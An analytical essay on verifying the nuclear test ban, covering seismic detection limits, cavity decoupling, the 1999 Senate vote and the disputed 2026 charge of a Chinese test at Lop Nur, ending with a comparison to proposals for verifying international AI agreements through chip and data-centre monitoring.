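The treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion but gives no technical definition of one. According to a State Department fact sheet that the National Research Council quotes, all parties understood by the end of the negotiations that weapons tests were not allowed to produce any nuclear yield. Laboratories may still run computer models and "subcritical" experiments, in which ordinary explosives compress plutonium or uranium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

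The treaty also bans hydronuclear tests, which start a chain reaction that releases less energy than the chemical explosive used to set it off. The council judged these tests essentially impossible to detect from a distance by any known method. A tester can fire one inside a strong container, and it might be hard to tell from a legal experiment even with instruments at the site.

Seismologists could measure explosions at earlier limits, such as 150 kt or magnitude 4.75, but they cannot measure down to a limit of zero, as the Joint Chiefs had complained in 1963 and Livermore in 1985. Anyone who called the CTBT verifiable therefore could not mean that every violation would be caught.

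The Clinton administration used the term "effective verification", which means catching militarily significant cheating early enough to respond. The physicist Sidney Drell told the Senate in 1999 that the United States could detect tests that threatened its security in time for "prompt and effective counteraction". According to an official description quoted by Sykes, a presidential directive set the goal of identifying "with high confidence" hidden tests of "about a few kilotons" in broad areas of the world.

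American officials had made their standard for adequate verification much stricter since 1958, mainly by requiring monitors to detect decoupled tests. The new goal of a few kilotons was close to the 5 kt of 1958, but it covered tests that someone was trying to hide. If a cavity weakens the signal by a factor of 70, a 3 kt test looks like a coupled explosion of about 43 tons, which is less than a hundredth of 5 kt.

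### The monitoring system

In 1963 the nuclear powers agreed to monitor one another with their own instruments. By the 1990s other countries no longer wanted to depend on American intelligence, so the comprehensive treaty provided for an International Monitoring System (IMS) that shares its data with all members. Its 50 primary seismic stations send data continuously to a centre in Vienna, and 120 auxiliary stations supply more on request. Another 11 stations detect sound in the oceans, and 60 detect very low-pitched sound in the air. A further 80 sample the air for radioactive dust, and half of these are also meant to detect radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out through rock.

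The Vienna centre locates events and screens out those that are clearly natural, for example because they were too deep. Member governments, not the centre, judge whether any of the rest were nuclear tests, and they can add their own intelligence.

The designers of the seismic network aimed to detect events of magnitude 4.0, or roughly 1 kt, anywhere in the world. By 2007, with only 38 primary stations sending data, the network had a 90 percent chance of detecting an event of magnitude 3.8 anywhere and 3.4 in Asia, Europe and North Africa. The National Research Council converts these magnitudes into coupled yields of 220 to 560 tons worldwide and 90 to 220 tons in the better-covered regions, depending on how well the rock transmits seismic waves.

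The network did better than intended largely because of regional waves. Its planners had worked mostly from experience with distant stations, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). When Soviet records from Central Asia later became available, seismologists found 26 nuclear explosions at Semipalatinsk that Western analysts using distant stations had not recognised at the time. Most were below a kiloton.

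The treaty also provides for on-site inspections of up to 1,000 square kilometres, twice the area that the Western powers had proposed in 1963. The National Research Council thought inspectors would very probably find evidence of a test above 0.1 kt if they had a precise location and the host did not obstruct them. But members gain the right to demand an inspection, and an Executive Council that can approve their requests, only when the treaty enters into force. Until then, governments can build and run the monitoring stations but cannot send inspectors to investigate what the stations detect. Entry into force requires ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States and China, neither of which had ratified by 2012.

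### A false alarm in the Kara Sea

On 14 August 1997 Russia apparently carried out a subcritical experiment at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site, and American intelligence agencies noticed the activity. Two days later seismometers recorded a small event in the region. If it had been a coupled explosion, its yield would have been about 50 tons.

Sykes used news reports and public seismic data to reconstruct what happened next. The US government first located the event with only two stations, both in southern Scandinavia, and someone entered the coordinates of an earlier nuclear test. On 18 August the CIA issued an alert that Russia had probably tested a nuclear device, and the State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to complain.

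Yet within hours, the new monitoring system's data centre had placed the event well offshore. Over the next few weeks, seismologists in the United States, Norway, France and Britain identified it as a small earthquake under the Kara Sea, and analysts also found aftershocks. In November the CIA conceded that the event "was not nuclear", but maintained that experts could not say for certain whether it was an earthquake or an explosion.

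The seismic network had worked well. Officials made the mistake by reaching a conclusion on too little data, and they were slow to withdraw it. The zero-yield rule also made the mistake easier, because subcritical experiments, which it allows, use much of the same equipment as nuclear tests. A satellite image of legal activity can therefore look like preparation for a violation, and any small earthquake nearby then seems to confirm the suspicion.

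### The Senate debate of 1999

On 30 September 1999 Trent Lott, the Senate's Republican leader, suddenly scheduled a vote on the treaty after refusing for two years to bring it to the floor. Opponents had spent months secretly preparing briefing books, while the administration had put no senior official in charge of winning support. Three days later *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests well enough to ensure compliance and could not explain two events at Novaya Zemlya in September. Only one witness, the CIA's deputy director, dealt specifically with verification, and he testified in secret. By then Congress had abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, whose 1988 report had covered many of the same questions.

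Lott told the Senate that a cavity could make a 70 kt test look like a 1 kt test, which the monitoring system "will not be able to detect". He cited Larry Turnbull, an intelligence scientist who considered decoupling credible for many countries because the mining and oil industries already knew how to make large cavities. Senator Jesse Helms made a similar claim about a 60 kt test. James Woolsey, a former director of central intelligence, did not believe "that the zero level is verifiable". Paul Robinson, the director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, said that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept to zero while others tested up to the limit of detection.

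On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, leaving it short of the 67 votes it needed. Verification was only part of the reason it failed, since many senators also doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing them.

Lott's claim, which the National Research Council later rejected, was wrong. He had applied Sterling's decoupling factor to an explosion about 180 times larger. Decoupling an explosion that large would require a cavity about 175 metres across at a depth of 900 metres. Even in such a cavity, the signal would have a magnitude of about 4.05 to 4.45, above the network designers' target of 4.0.

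Sykes published a point-by-point reply in 2000. On 23 September 1999, the date of one of the suspected Russian tests, Norwegian seismologists could have detected an event at Novaya Zemlya as small as magnitude 1.84, but recorded nothing. He estimated that any coupled explosion that day was therefore no larger than about one ton, and any decoupled one in hard rock no larger than about 15 tons. Several senators had claimed that Russia was testing in a large granite cave there. Sykes replied that the test site has no granite, and that deep caves usually fill with water, which would prevent muffling.

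Turnbull had also listed two Soviet explosions in mines as known cases of evasive testing, but neither was decoupled. Stations around the world clearly recorded the first, a 2.1 kt explosion to break up ore in 1972. A Norwegian array recorded the second, a 0.3 kt explosion in a Ukrainian coal mine in 1979. This second case helps Sykes less than he suggests, because the recording had not led anyone to identify the explosion publicly. Seismologists published its magnitude in 1993, the year after *The New York Times* had reported the explosion.

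Another dispute was over existing caverns. A chart by William Leith of the US Geological Survey seemed to show that some in hard rock could fully muffle a 15 kt explosion, but it compared the caverns' volumes and took little account of depth. One was a skating rink in Norway, only 25 to 50 metres below the surface, where the gas from an explosion would probably break out. After allowing for depth, Sykes put the limit for the caverns on Leith's list at about 1.5 kt.

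Sykes was campaigning for the treaty, but the American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America had reached a similar conclusion before the vote. They considered decoupling credible only for countries with long testing experience, and only up to "a few kilotons". Neither they nor Sykes claimed that monitors could catch every test below that size.

### The better case against the treaty

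The opponents had stronger arguments that did not depend on 70 kt explosions. Woolsey was right that nobody can verify a limit of zero, so it matters a lot whether the tests that escape detection are worth carrying out, as they might be for Russia.

Russian experts say that their country conducted about 90 hydronuclear experiments up to 1990. The National Research Council concluded that such experiments had been much more integral to weapons development in the Soviet Union than in the United States, and that more of them could help Russia maintain or modernise its weapons. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian atomic energy minister, classed experiments that released less than a ton of nuclear energy as laboratory work, not weapons tests. His view gave American critics some reason to fear that Russia would interpret the ban more loosely than they did. The National Academy of Sciences thought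 that Russia could develop a battlefield weapon with a 10-ton yield, and be reasonably confident that it would work, using only tests in the kilogram range.

Robinson objected that the two sides would not comply equally. An American president who ordered illegal tests would have to fear Congress, the press and the laboratories' own staff, while a more closed government could more easily keep such tests secret. If so, the treaty would constrain the United States more than its rivals.

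American history complicates this argument. During the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, the United States carried out 46 hydronuclear experiments to check whether certain weapons could produce a nuclear explosion by accident. Eisenhower permitted them by deciding that they did not count as nuclear tests. The largest released nuclear energy equivalent to only about 5 grams of TNT, but an open society had still kept the experiments secret.

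The United States had also stopped testing before the Senate voted and did not resume afterwards, so rejecting the treaty did not remove the inequality that worried Robinson. Rejection left both the United States and Russia free to resume testing openly.

### How hard would a hidden test be?

In April 2000 General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to study the technical questions from the Senate debate. The academy's committee included three former directors of the weapons laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*. The committee concluded in 2002 that nobody could reliably hide an underground test larger than 1 or 2 kt. The National Research Council, the academies' research arm, reached much the same conclusion in 2012.

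The figure of 1 or 2 kt is a judgement rather than a measurement. Multiplying a detection limit of 100 tons by a decoupling factor of 70 gives 7 kt. The National Academy of Sciences rejected that figure as implausible because the tester would have to overcome too many obstacles at once.

The first difficulty is making the cavity. Engineers can dissolve one out of salt, but this takes about seven cubic metres of fresh water for each cubic metre of salt, so a cavity 73 metres across, for a 5 kt test, would need about 1.4 million cubic metres of water. The tester would have to dispose of the brine secretly and then pump the cavity dry. If a 1 kt test in hard rock needs a cavity with a radius of 25 metres, as the National Research Council suggests, the tester would have to dig out and hide about 65,000 cubic metres of rock.

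Depth is another constraint. A shallow cavity has to be larger, and gas escapes from it more easily. But air-filled cavities in salt tend to collapse at depths greater than about 900 to 1,300 metres. In the 1980s Soviet engineers used 15 nuclear explosions to make storage cavities in salt near Astrakhan, most of them close to this limit. Within several years most of the cavities, and perhaps all, had closed.

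The tester also has to contain the gas. A coupled explosion melts the surrounding rock, which helps trap radioactive material, but a decoupled one leaves any cracks in the cavity wall open and forces gas against them at 100 to 150 times atmospheric pressure. Even coupled tests often leaked. Russian scientists report that every underground test at Novaya Zemlya released radioactivity, as did about half of those at Semipalatinsk. In 1993 American scientists added two chemical tracers to a 1 kt chemical explosion under Nevada, and Sykes reports that they were still detecting both at the surface months later.

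A new design may also explode with more force than expected. The Azgir result suggests that an overloaded cavity could then reveal the test.

The decoupling factor is also uncertain. The council used 70 for salt and 20 to 40 for hard rock, but thought a cautious cheater would count on no more than 10 to 20 in hard rock and keep any test there below 500 tons.

The council also calculated what seismic stations could detect if the tester overcame all these problems. Its estimates for distant stations apply to Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America:

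| Stations and chance of detection | Magnitude | Coupled yield | Decoupled in salt (factor 70) | Decoupled in hard rock (factor 20–40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1,600 km, 10% | 2.2 | 6 tons | 0.4 kt | 0.1–0.2 kt |
| Within 1,600 km, 90% | 2.8 | 20 tons | 1.6 kt | 0.4–0.9 kt |
| Farther away, 10% | 3.0 | 40 tons | 2.5 kt | 0.7–1.4 kt |
| Farther away, 90% | 3.4 | 90 tons | 6.2 kt | 1.7–3.6 kt |

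A country planning to cheat would want to be fairly sure of escaping detection, so the rows for a 10 percent chance of detection matter most to it. The risk also grows with each test, and a country with a 90 percent chance of hiding one test has only a 73 percent chance of hiding three.

An opponent of the treaty could fairly point to the third row, where a 2.5 kt test in salt has a 90 percent chance of escaping distant stations. The council replied that nobody had achieved a decoupling factor of 70 with a test of a kiloton or more, that Russia has few suitable salt domes because most of the Soviet ones are in Kazakhstan, and that intelligence agencies would probably notice the mining. This reply is reasonable, but outsiders cannot fully check the claim about intelligence agencies because much of what those agencies can detect is secret. The council's seismologists also relied heavily on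 Sykes's research, so their conclusions are not wholly independent of his.

### North Korea provides a trial

On 9 October 2006 North Korea carried out its first nuclear test. US intelligence put the yield at less than a kiloton and found radioactive debris in air samples. The National Research Council reports that monitors readily detected, located and identified both this explosion and a second test in 2009. Stations outside the official network later helped seismologists refine the locations.

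This was useful evidence because the explosion was below the 1 kt that the network's planners had aimed to detect. But it did not test the network against evasion, because North Korea announced the explosion and wanted the world to know about it. North Korea is also relatively easy to monitor, because its old rock transmits seismic waves well and it has no known salt deposits.

### What a hidden test could teach

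Whether an undetected test matters depends on what the tester learns from it. The National Research Council compared countries with little testing experience to countries with a lot, such as Russia and China. Its estimates refer to boosted weapons, which use a little fusion fuel to strengthen a fission explosion, and thermonuclear weapons, which use a fission explosion to set off a separate fusion stage.

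| Yield | Chance of hiding it | Inexperienced country | Experienced country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 ton | Good | Practice with weapons physics | Safety checks and some simple fission designs |
| 1–100 tons | Depends strongly on the place | Safety checks and work on simple designs | New weapons of very low yield |
| 100 tons–1 kt | Poor without evasion, better with it | Improved fission designs | Full tests of compact weapons up to 1 kt |
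| 1–10 kt | Poor even with evasion | First work on boosted weapons | Boosted and some thermonuclear weapons of low yield |
| Above 10 kt | None | Eventually, full thermonuclear weapons | New types of strategic weapon |

These estimates fit the administration's goal of catching tests of a few kilotons. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, told the Senate in 1999 that a country would need tests of about 10 kt to gain much confidence in a new thermonuclear design. American practice supports this, since the yields of US tests between 1980 and 1984 were most often between 7 and 20 kt, and only about 5 percent were below 1 kt. A country that wants a simple bomb may not need a nuclear test. The United States did not test the Hiroshima design before using it, and South Africa built six weapons without testing any.

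But military significance depends on who is judging it. The council acknowledged that Russia could develop small battlefield weapons that would threaten its neighbours, including American allies. It considered this tolerable because Russia could develop them with or without the treaty, and the United States could respond without testing. A government on Russia's border might find this less reassuring.

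The National Research Council also accepted that nobody could rule out a nuclear surprise "with absolute certainty", whether or not the treaty was in force. Supporters of effective verification thought it enough that a cheating country probably could not develop a new strategic weapon unnoticed. But a senator who wanted proof that no country was testing at all could accept every number in both studies and still vote against the treaty.

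## The accusation that China hid a test at Lop Nur (2019–2026)

From 2019, American officials accused Russia and China of conducting very small nuclear tests, of the kind the National Research Council had acknowledged monitors could miss. That year the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, said Russia was "probably" conducting low-yield tests, according to CSIS. He also said China was preparing one at Lop Nur, its test site in Xinjiang, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an analysis by the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM.

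In August 2019 the State Department reported that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before. The Arms Control Association notes that the department did not allege a violation. The phrase "tests or experiments" could also cover subcritical experiments, which the CTBT allows. According to PISM, the department added in its 2020 report that China was blocking the treaty organisation's access to its seismic sensors.

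On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary later said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions, Newsday reported. In early November Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the CIA director had confirmed to him that there were signs of foreign tests with a nuclear yield, according to The Washington Times (2025). Three months later the US government accused China of hiding a specific nuclear test.

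### The charge and the denial

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to hide its testing and was preparing for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons". The United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations under the CTBT.

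DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw presented the evidence on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. A seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He declined to give a yield or to say whether the government had any evidence besides the seismic readings.

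China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. DiNanno had mentioned Trump's announcement just before making the charge. But *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026), a commentary from a Japanese research institute, describes the connection between the charge and any return to testing as unclear. Even if the United States had a political motive for publicising the evidence, the evidence could still be correct.

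### What the monitoring system recorded

The station, at Makanchi, belongs to the International Monitoring System (IMS), so the treaty organisation had the same record. On the day of DiNanno's speech, its head replied in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) that the system had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding.

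On 17 February, Floyd (2026) said in a second statement that the system had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. He said the system could identify an explosion as consistent with a nuclear test if its yield was at least 500 tons. Both events were far below that level, and he said nobody could determine their cause with confidence from these data alone.

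Osugi found it unclear why the organisation had changed its account. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the first was about identification and the second about detection. But the first was still too strong, because analysts who cannot tell what caused an event cannot say that it is inconsistent with a muffled test. An earlier *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2025) had gone further, claiming that the system "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion". No seismic network can do that, and this overstatement made the organisation's later caution look like a retreat.

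A signal this weak was likely to be hard to interpret. Its waves were about 4.5 times smaller than the smallest the National Research Council thought distant stations could reliably detect in Asia, but its magnitude was close to the council's detection limit for stations within 1,600 km. So it is not surprising that Makanchi recorded the event and more distant stations apparently did not.

The location is also uncertain. Floyd gave approximate coordinates for the two events, which are about 60 km apart. Osugi puts them well over 100 km from the test site, although Yeaw had placed the explosion at the site itself. With data from one station, analysts can estimate the direction the waves came from, and can estimate the distance from the delay between the P-waves and the slower S-waves. Both estimates are rough for weak signals, so the two events may have occurred at the same place, and that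 place may have been the test site, but the public record does not establish either.

### Was it an explosion?

NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological organisation, analysed the signal independently. The Arms Control Association quotes its finding that the P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves, which is often true of explosions. NORSAR added that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when there is only one good station, and that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation".

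The number of stations matters because an earthquake's S-waves are weak in some directions, and a station in one of those directions may record something that looks like an explosion. Stations on other sides of the event would probably reveal the difference. Seismologists also could not tell the two apart by comparing surface waves with P-waves, because such a small event usually produces surface waves too weak to measure.

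Yeaw and NORSAR therefore agreed on the main feature of the signal but disagreed about how much it proved. Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's work on verification, told Brumfiel that the event could still have been natural. Yeaw may have had better data. He said he had looked at additional information, but he did not release it.

The seismologist Ivan Kitov reprocessed the IMS data to look for more small events. Standard software detects sudden increases in ground motion, but Kitov compared the recordings with those of 76 known events in the region. Two events close together send waves along nearly the same path and leave records of similar shape, so a computer can recognise a weak signal by its resemblance to a stronger one. This method can lower the detection threshold about tenfold.

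Kitov searched an area of roughly 780 by 750 km. He covered three days because he did not know which time zone the reported date referred to. The standard catalogue listed one event there on 22 June, with a magnitude of 3.87, and none the day before or after. His method found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 happened between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggested to him that most were from mining and other industry.

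He did not identify any of them as a nuclear test, but the search cannot rule one out. At this range, the method works only within several kilometres of a known event, so it could miss an explosion somewhere new. An analyst also still needed to check its automatic results. The search does show that small seismic events are common in the wider region, at about ten a day. But most were at places already known to be active, so we cannot infer from this rate how unusual an event near the test site would be.

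CSIS compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. Its analysts considered this inconclusive, because a test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site or in a tunnel without leaving a visible trace. They also searched earthquake databases and found only a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 km away, at 6:38 p.m. local time. That was the same minute as the event in Kitov's standard catalogue and more than an hour after the signals at Makanchi.

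### How large could the explosion have been?

If the event was an explosion, its magnitude gives a rough idea of its yield. The Semipalatinsk relation published in 1992 is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

With m at 2.75, subtracting 4.45 leaves −1.70, and dividing by 0.75 gives −2.27. The yield of a coupled explosion is therefore 10 to the power −2.27, or 0.0054 kt, which is about 5 tons. For a decoupled explosion, multiplying by 20 gives about 110 tons, and multiplying by 70 gives about 380 tons.

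This range is uncertain because the relation comes from a different test site and much larger explosions. The relation also assumes that testers bury smaller bombs less deeply, but someone trying to hide a small test might bury the bomb as deep as a 1 kt one. The magnitude would then fall by a full unit for each tenfold drop in yield, and a magnitude of 2.75 would correspond to about 20 tons.

The calculation also treats the decoupling factor as a ratio of yields, but it is a ratio of wave sizes. If we keep 0.75 throughout, we must add back the magnitude lost through decoupling (1.3 units for a factor of 20 and 1.85 for a factor of 70) before converting to yield, which gives about 290 tons and 1.6 kt.

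Other estimates fall in much the same range:

| Estimate | If coupled | If decoupled |
|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk relation | About 5 tons | 110–380 tons |
| Same relation, but buried as deep as 1 kt | About 20 tons | 400 tons–1.4 kt |
| NORSAR, as reported by Osugi | 3–15 tons | not given |
| Dando, as reported by Brumfiel | Perhaps tens of tons | Hundreds of tons, perhaps 1 kt |
| US government, as reported by SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) | 10 tons | 200–400 tons (SWP's calculation) |

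The higher figures for decoupled explosions depend on the factor of 70, which applies to salt. CSIS considers Lop Nur suitable for decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. But a salt lake can exist without a thick layer of salt hundreds of metres below it, and the Arms Control Association reports that China's tests there were in granite and other rock. For hard rock, the National Research Council gave factors of 20 to 40. Kitov cites chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities that gave factors of only 5 to 10. Those factors would put the yield at Lop Nur between about 27 and 54 tons by the first method in the table.

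Even the highest of these figures is below the "few kilotons" that the Clinton administration wanted to be able to identify. If the American charge is true, China carried out a test that the treaty prohibits but that was too small to be covered by this standard of effective verification.

### An explanation that fits almost any signal

Stations recorded a faint signal. A decoupled test should produce one, but so would a small earthquake or a chemical blast. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) quotes Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, as saying that a chemical explosion of "only a few to several tons" could account for the shaking.

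A signal is evidence for a secret test only if it is more likely to occur with a test than without one. If someone initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China tested that day, a signal that is twice as likely with a muffled test as without one raises the chance to about 18 percent. A signal that is 20 times as likely raises it to 69 percent. Yeaw and NORSAR's dispute over the P-waves and S-waves is about which of these ratios is closer to the truth. Assuming that China used decoupling does not help settle the dispute, because it makes a weak signal compatible with a large test but does not make an earthquake less likely.

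The same assumption can also explain missing evidence. If the signal had been ten times weaker, or if no station had recorded anything, an accuser could say the cavity had worked better. After finding no sign of a test, CSIS wrote that if the charge was true, China must have gone to great lengths to hide it. This is correct, but it means the lack of visible activity cannot count strongly against the charge. An accuser who allowed any yield and any decoupling factor could make the charge about almost any day.

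SWP, a German foreign-policy institute, makes a stronger case for a test, while accepting that the evidence is inconclusive. It argues that the second signal could have come from the cavity collapsing after the explosion. Explosions sometimes produce such pairs of signals, but so do earthquakes. A collapse should also have happened at the same place as the explosion, so the argument requires the 60 km between the published locations to be an error. And if the cavity collapsed within seconds, its wall may not have stayed elastic, and the decoupling factor was then probably lower. The factor was only 12 to 15 in the overloaded cavity at Azgir.

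SWP then multiplies 10 tons by 20 to 40 and argues that the resulting yield of 200 to 400 tons points to a nuclear explosion, because legal experiments are less powerful. This argument is circular, because the yield is that large only if there was decoupling, and the main reason to suppose decoupling is the belief that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without that assumption, the signal corresponds to an explosion of about 10 tons or to no explosion. SWP also describes 20 to 40 as a minimum, whereas the National Research Council thought a cautious cheater in hard rock would count on no more than 10 to 20.

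SWP also argues that China has not offered a convincing explanation, but this only weakly supports the charge. Although an innocent government could presumably help itself by publishing its seismic records, China is secretive about its nuclear sites in general. According to SWP, both China and Russia turned down the Biden administration's invitation to observe activities at the American test site. China would therefore be expected to stay silent whether or not it had tested.

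There are better reasons to take the accusation seriously. China has carried out only 45 announced tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, so it has more to learn from new ones. Satellite images show new tunnels and drilling at Lop Nur, and Renny Babiarz, an imagery analyst quoted by Science, thinks that two recent shafts are "most likely" for nuclear tests. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told Brumfiel that secret intelligence may support the American claim. These points make a Chinese test more plausible in general, but they are weak evidence that one took place on 22 June 2020. Similar construction is visible at the American and Russian sites, where both governments say they are not carrying out nuclear explosions.

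China might also have caused a nuclear explosion by accident during a safety experiment. CSIS points to an American safety test in 1957 that unexpectedly produced a yield equivalent to 500 tons of TNT. But DiNanno's charge implies that China had prepared a large cavity, which an accident would not explain.

### What could settle the question

A claim of decoupling can be tested if the accuser specifies a yield and a place. Scaling down the National Research Council's figure for 1 kt in hard rock gives a cavity of 13,000 to 26,000 cubic metres for a test of 200 to 400 tons, which is a sphere about 29 to 37 metres across. China would have had to dig out that much rock and put it somewhere. Older images would be a better test of this than the CSIS images, which cover only the three months before the event, because the digging could have happened earlier.

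China almost certainly has the most useful seismic data. Its earthquake administration runs a large network of seismometers, and most of the records are unavailable to foreigners. "Seismologists in China surely have such data sets," the geophysicist Paul Richards told Science. Records from several stations closer to the event could determine its position and depth. If it began more than a few kilometres down, it was almost certainly an earthquake. A shallow source under the test site, with weak S-waves in every direction, would be much stronger evidence of an explosion.

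Only radioactive material could prove that an explosion was nuclear. Kitov argues that gas from a cavity in hard rock could always escape through cracks, and that monitors would then easily detect the test. The United States has aircraft that collect air samples, but officials have not said whether they found anything in June 2020. Half of any xenon-133, the most useful gas, decays in about five days, so any such evidence would have to come from samples taken at the time. The lack of a published detection is weak evidence against the charge, because a government might keep such a result secret or a well-sealed cavity might have held the gas.

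On-site inspectors could still look for the cavity by measuring small changes in gravity and electrical resistance at the surface, or by using artificial vibrations to map empty spaces below. They would first need a better location, because the treaty limits their search to an area equal to a circle about 36 km across, which is too small to include both of the places that Floyd gave. But nobody can demand an inspection until the treaty enters into force.

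Osugi suggests less intrusive measures that the treaty also provides for, including formal requests for an explanation and advance notice of chemical explosions above 300 tons. The requests might have helped, but advance notice probably would not have, because a chemical blast of a few tons, well below the threshold for notice, could have produced this signal.

### A new decoupling experiment and a harder American line

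On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosion in P Tunnel at the Nevada test site to improve the detection of decoupled tests, according to the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. The agency said that China had conducted a decoupled test in 2020.

The researchers recorded the explosion with seismometers and with instruments that detect low-frequency sound, electromagnetic signals and escaping gas, which they had tagged with radioactive tracers. The measurements could help ease the shortage of decoupling experiments outside salt, which the National Research Council had complained about, and show which non-seismic signs a muffled explosion leaves. But a chemical explosion does not load a cavity wall the way a nuclear one does, as Murphey had warned in 1960. The experiment may help analysts interpret the 2020 recording, but it adds no information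 about what happened at Lop Nur that day.

The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) cites press reports that the Trump administration had quietly raised the alleged test with China, and that the two countries had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. Senior Chinese officials denied proposing such visits. In May the United States, Britain and France had also suggested talks among the five recognised nuclear powers on ways to detect "tests of any yield".

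On 8 October Yeaw repeated the charge at a public event at the United Nations and argued that the treaty's monitoring system was unfit to verify a ban with no lower limit. The American mission had advertised the event by calling the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Woolsey had made much the same objection in 1999, and it is true that the system cannot verify zero yield. But Yeaw also said that a recording from one of the system's own stations left almost no doubt about an explosion with a signal equivalent to about 10 tons. If he is right, the system can detect far smaller tests than it was designed to detect. NORSAR believes the recording is ambiguous, and if so, it supports his criticism of the system but not his confidence that China tested.

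## Whether debates on verifying AI agreements follow the same pattern

In 2026, while American officials were calling the test ban unverifiable, people in the AI industry were asking for ways to verify a new kind of agreement. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 employees of companies building the most advanced AI models published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026), who quotes the request, gave the number of signatures as 1,324 a few days later. Al Jazeera reported that in November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent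 oversight.

Few companies or countries would slow down alone, so each would need to know that its rivals were slowing down too. Some experts want a deal like those on nuclear arms, with verified limits on both sides (Fortune, 2026).

### Who compares AI with the test ban

Mauricio Baker's report *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) was an early comparison, and covered test bans as one of three types of nuclear treaty. Baker expected both nuclear and AI treaties to need ways of protecting secrets and countering well-funded cheats. But he thought governments would be less willing to accept costly checks on AI, which was then a fairly low security priority for them.

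In the Center for Humane Technology interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist, who works on technology policy at the Institute for Progress, cites the CTBT's seismic network as a technology that made an agreement possible. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, names Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as models in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The history only partly supports Fist and Amodo, because the comprehensive treaty came decades after the seismology was largely ready and is still not in force.

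Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of a Canadian university, draws the closest parallel in *Proving the Negative*. He argues that the American demand for seven inspections and the Soviet offer of three were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. He describes decoupling as a real effect that opponents of a ban could exploit by choosing the assumptions most favourable to a cheat. He expects the same with AI, where some objections will expose real defects and others will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". He limits the analogy to methods of verification, because a lasting lead in AI might give a country an advantage that no single nuclear test could.

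### What monitors would check

Companies create an AI model by training it, which means running a vast number of calculations on specialised chips. Using the finished model is called inference. Most verification proposals focus on the chips, because people can copy data and software but not hardware, and few companies can make the chips. Fist says Nvidia designs about 90 percent of the world's AI chips and TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of those.

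*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Monitors would need to confirm that each declared use of the chips took place as described, that it obeyed the rules, that declared data centres were not doing undeclared work, and that nobody had a hidden data centre. The paper proposes six ways to do this: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

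The rules could vary a great deal. Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting dangerous advances in AI altogether. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards such advances as a threat to human survival.

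Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They think countries cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then.

### How good would be good enough?

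These authors also disagree about what counts as adequate verification. Of two other useful studies, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines when each type of check would stop working, and *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers how to find hidden chips from their electricity use.

| Source | Smallest violation to catch | Required confidence | Assumed cheat |
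|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of advanced chips used for several months | 90%, as an example | A state determined to hide it |
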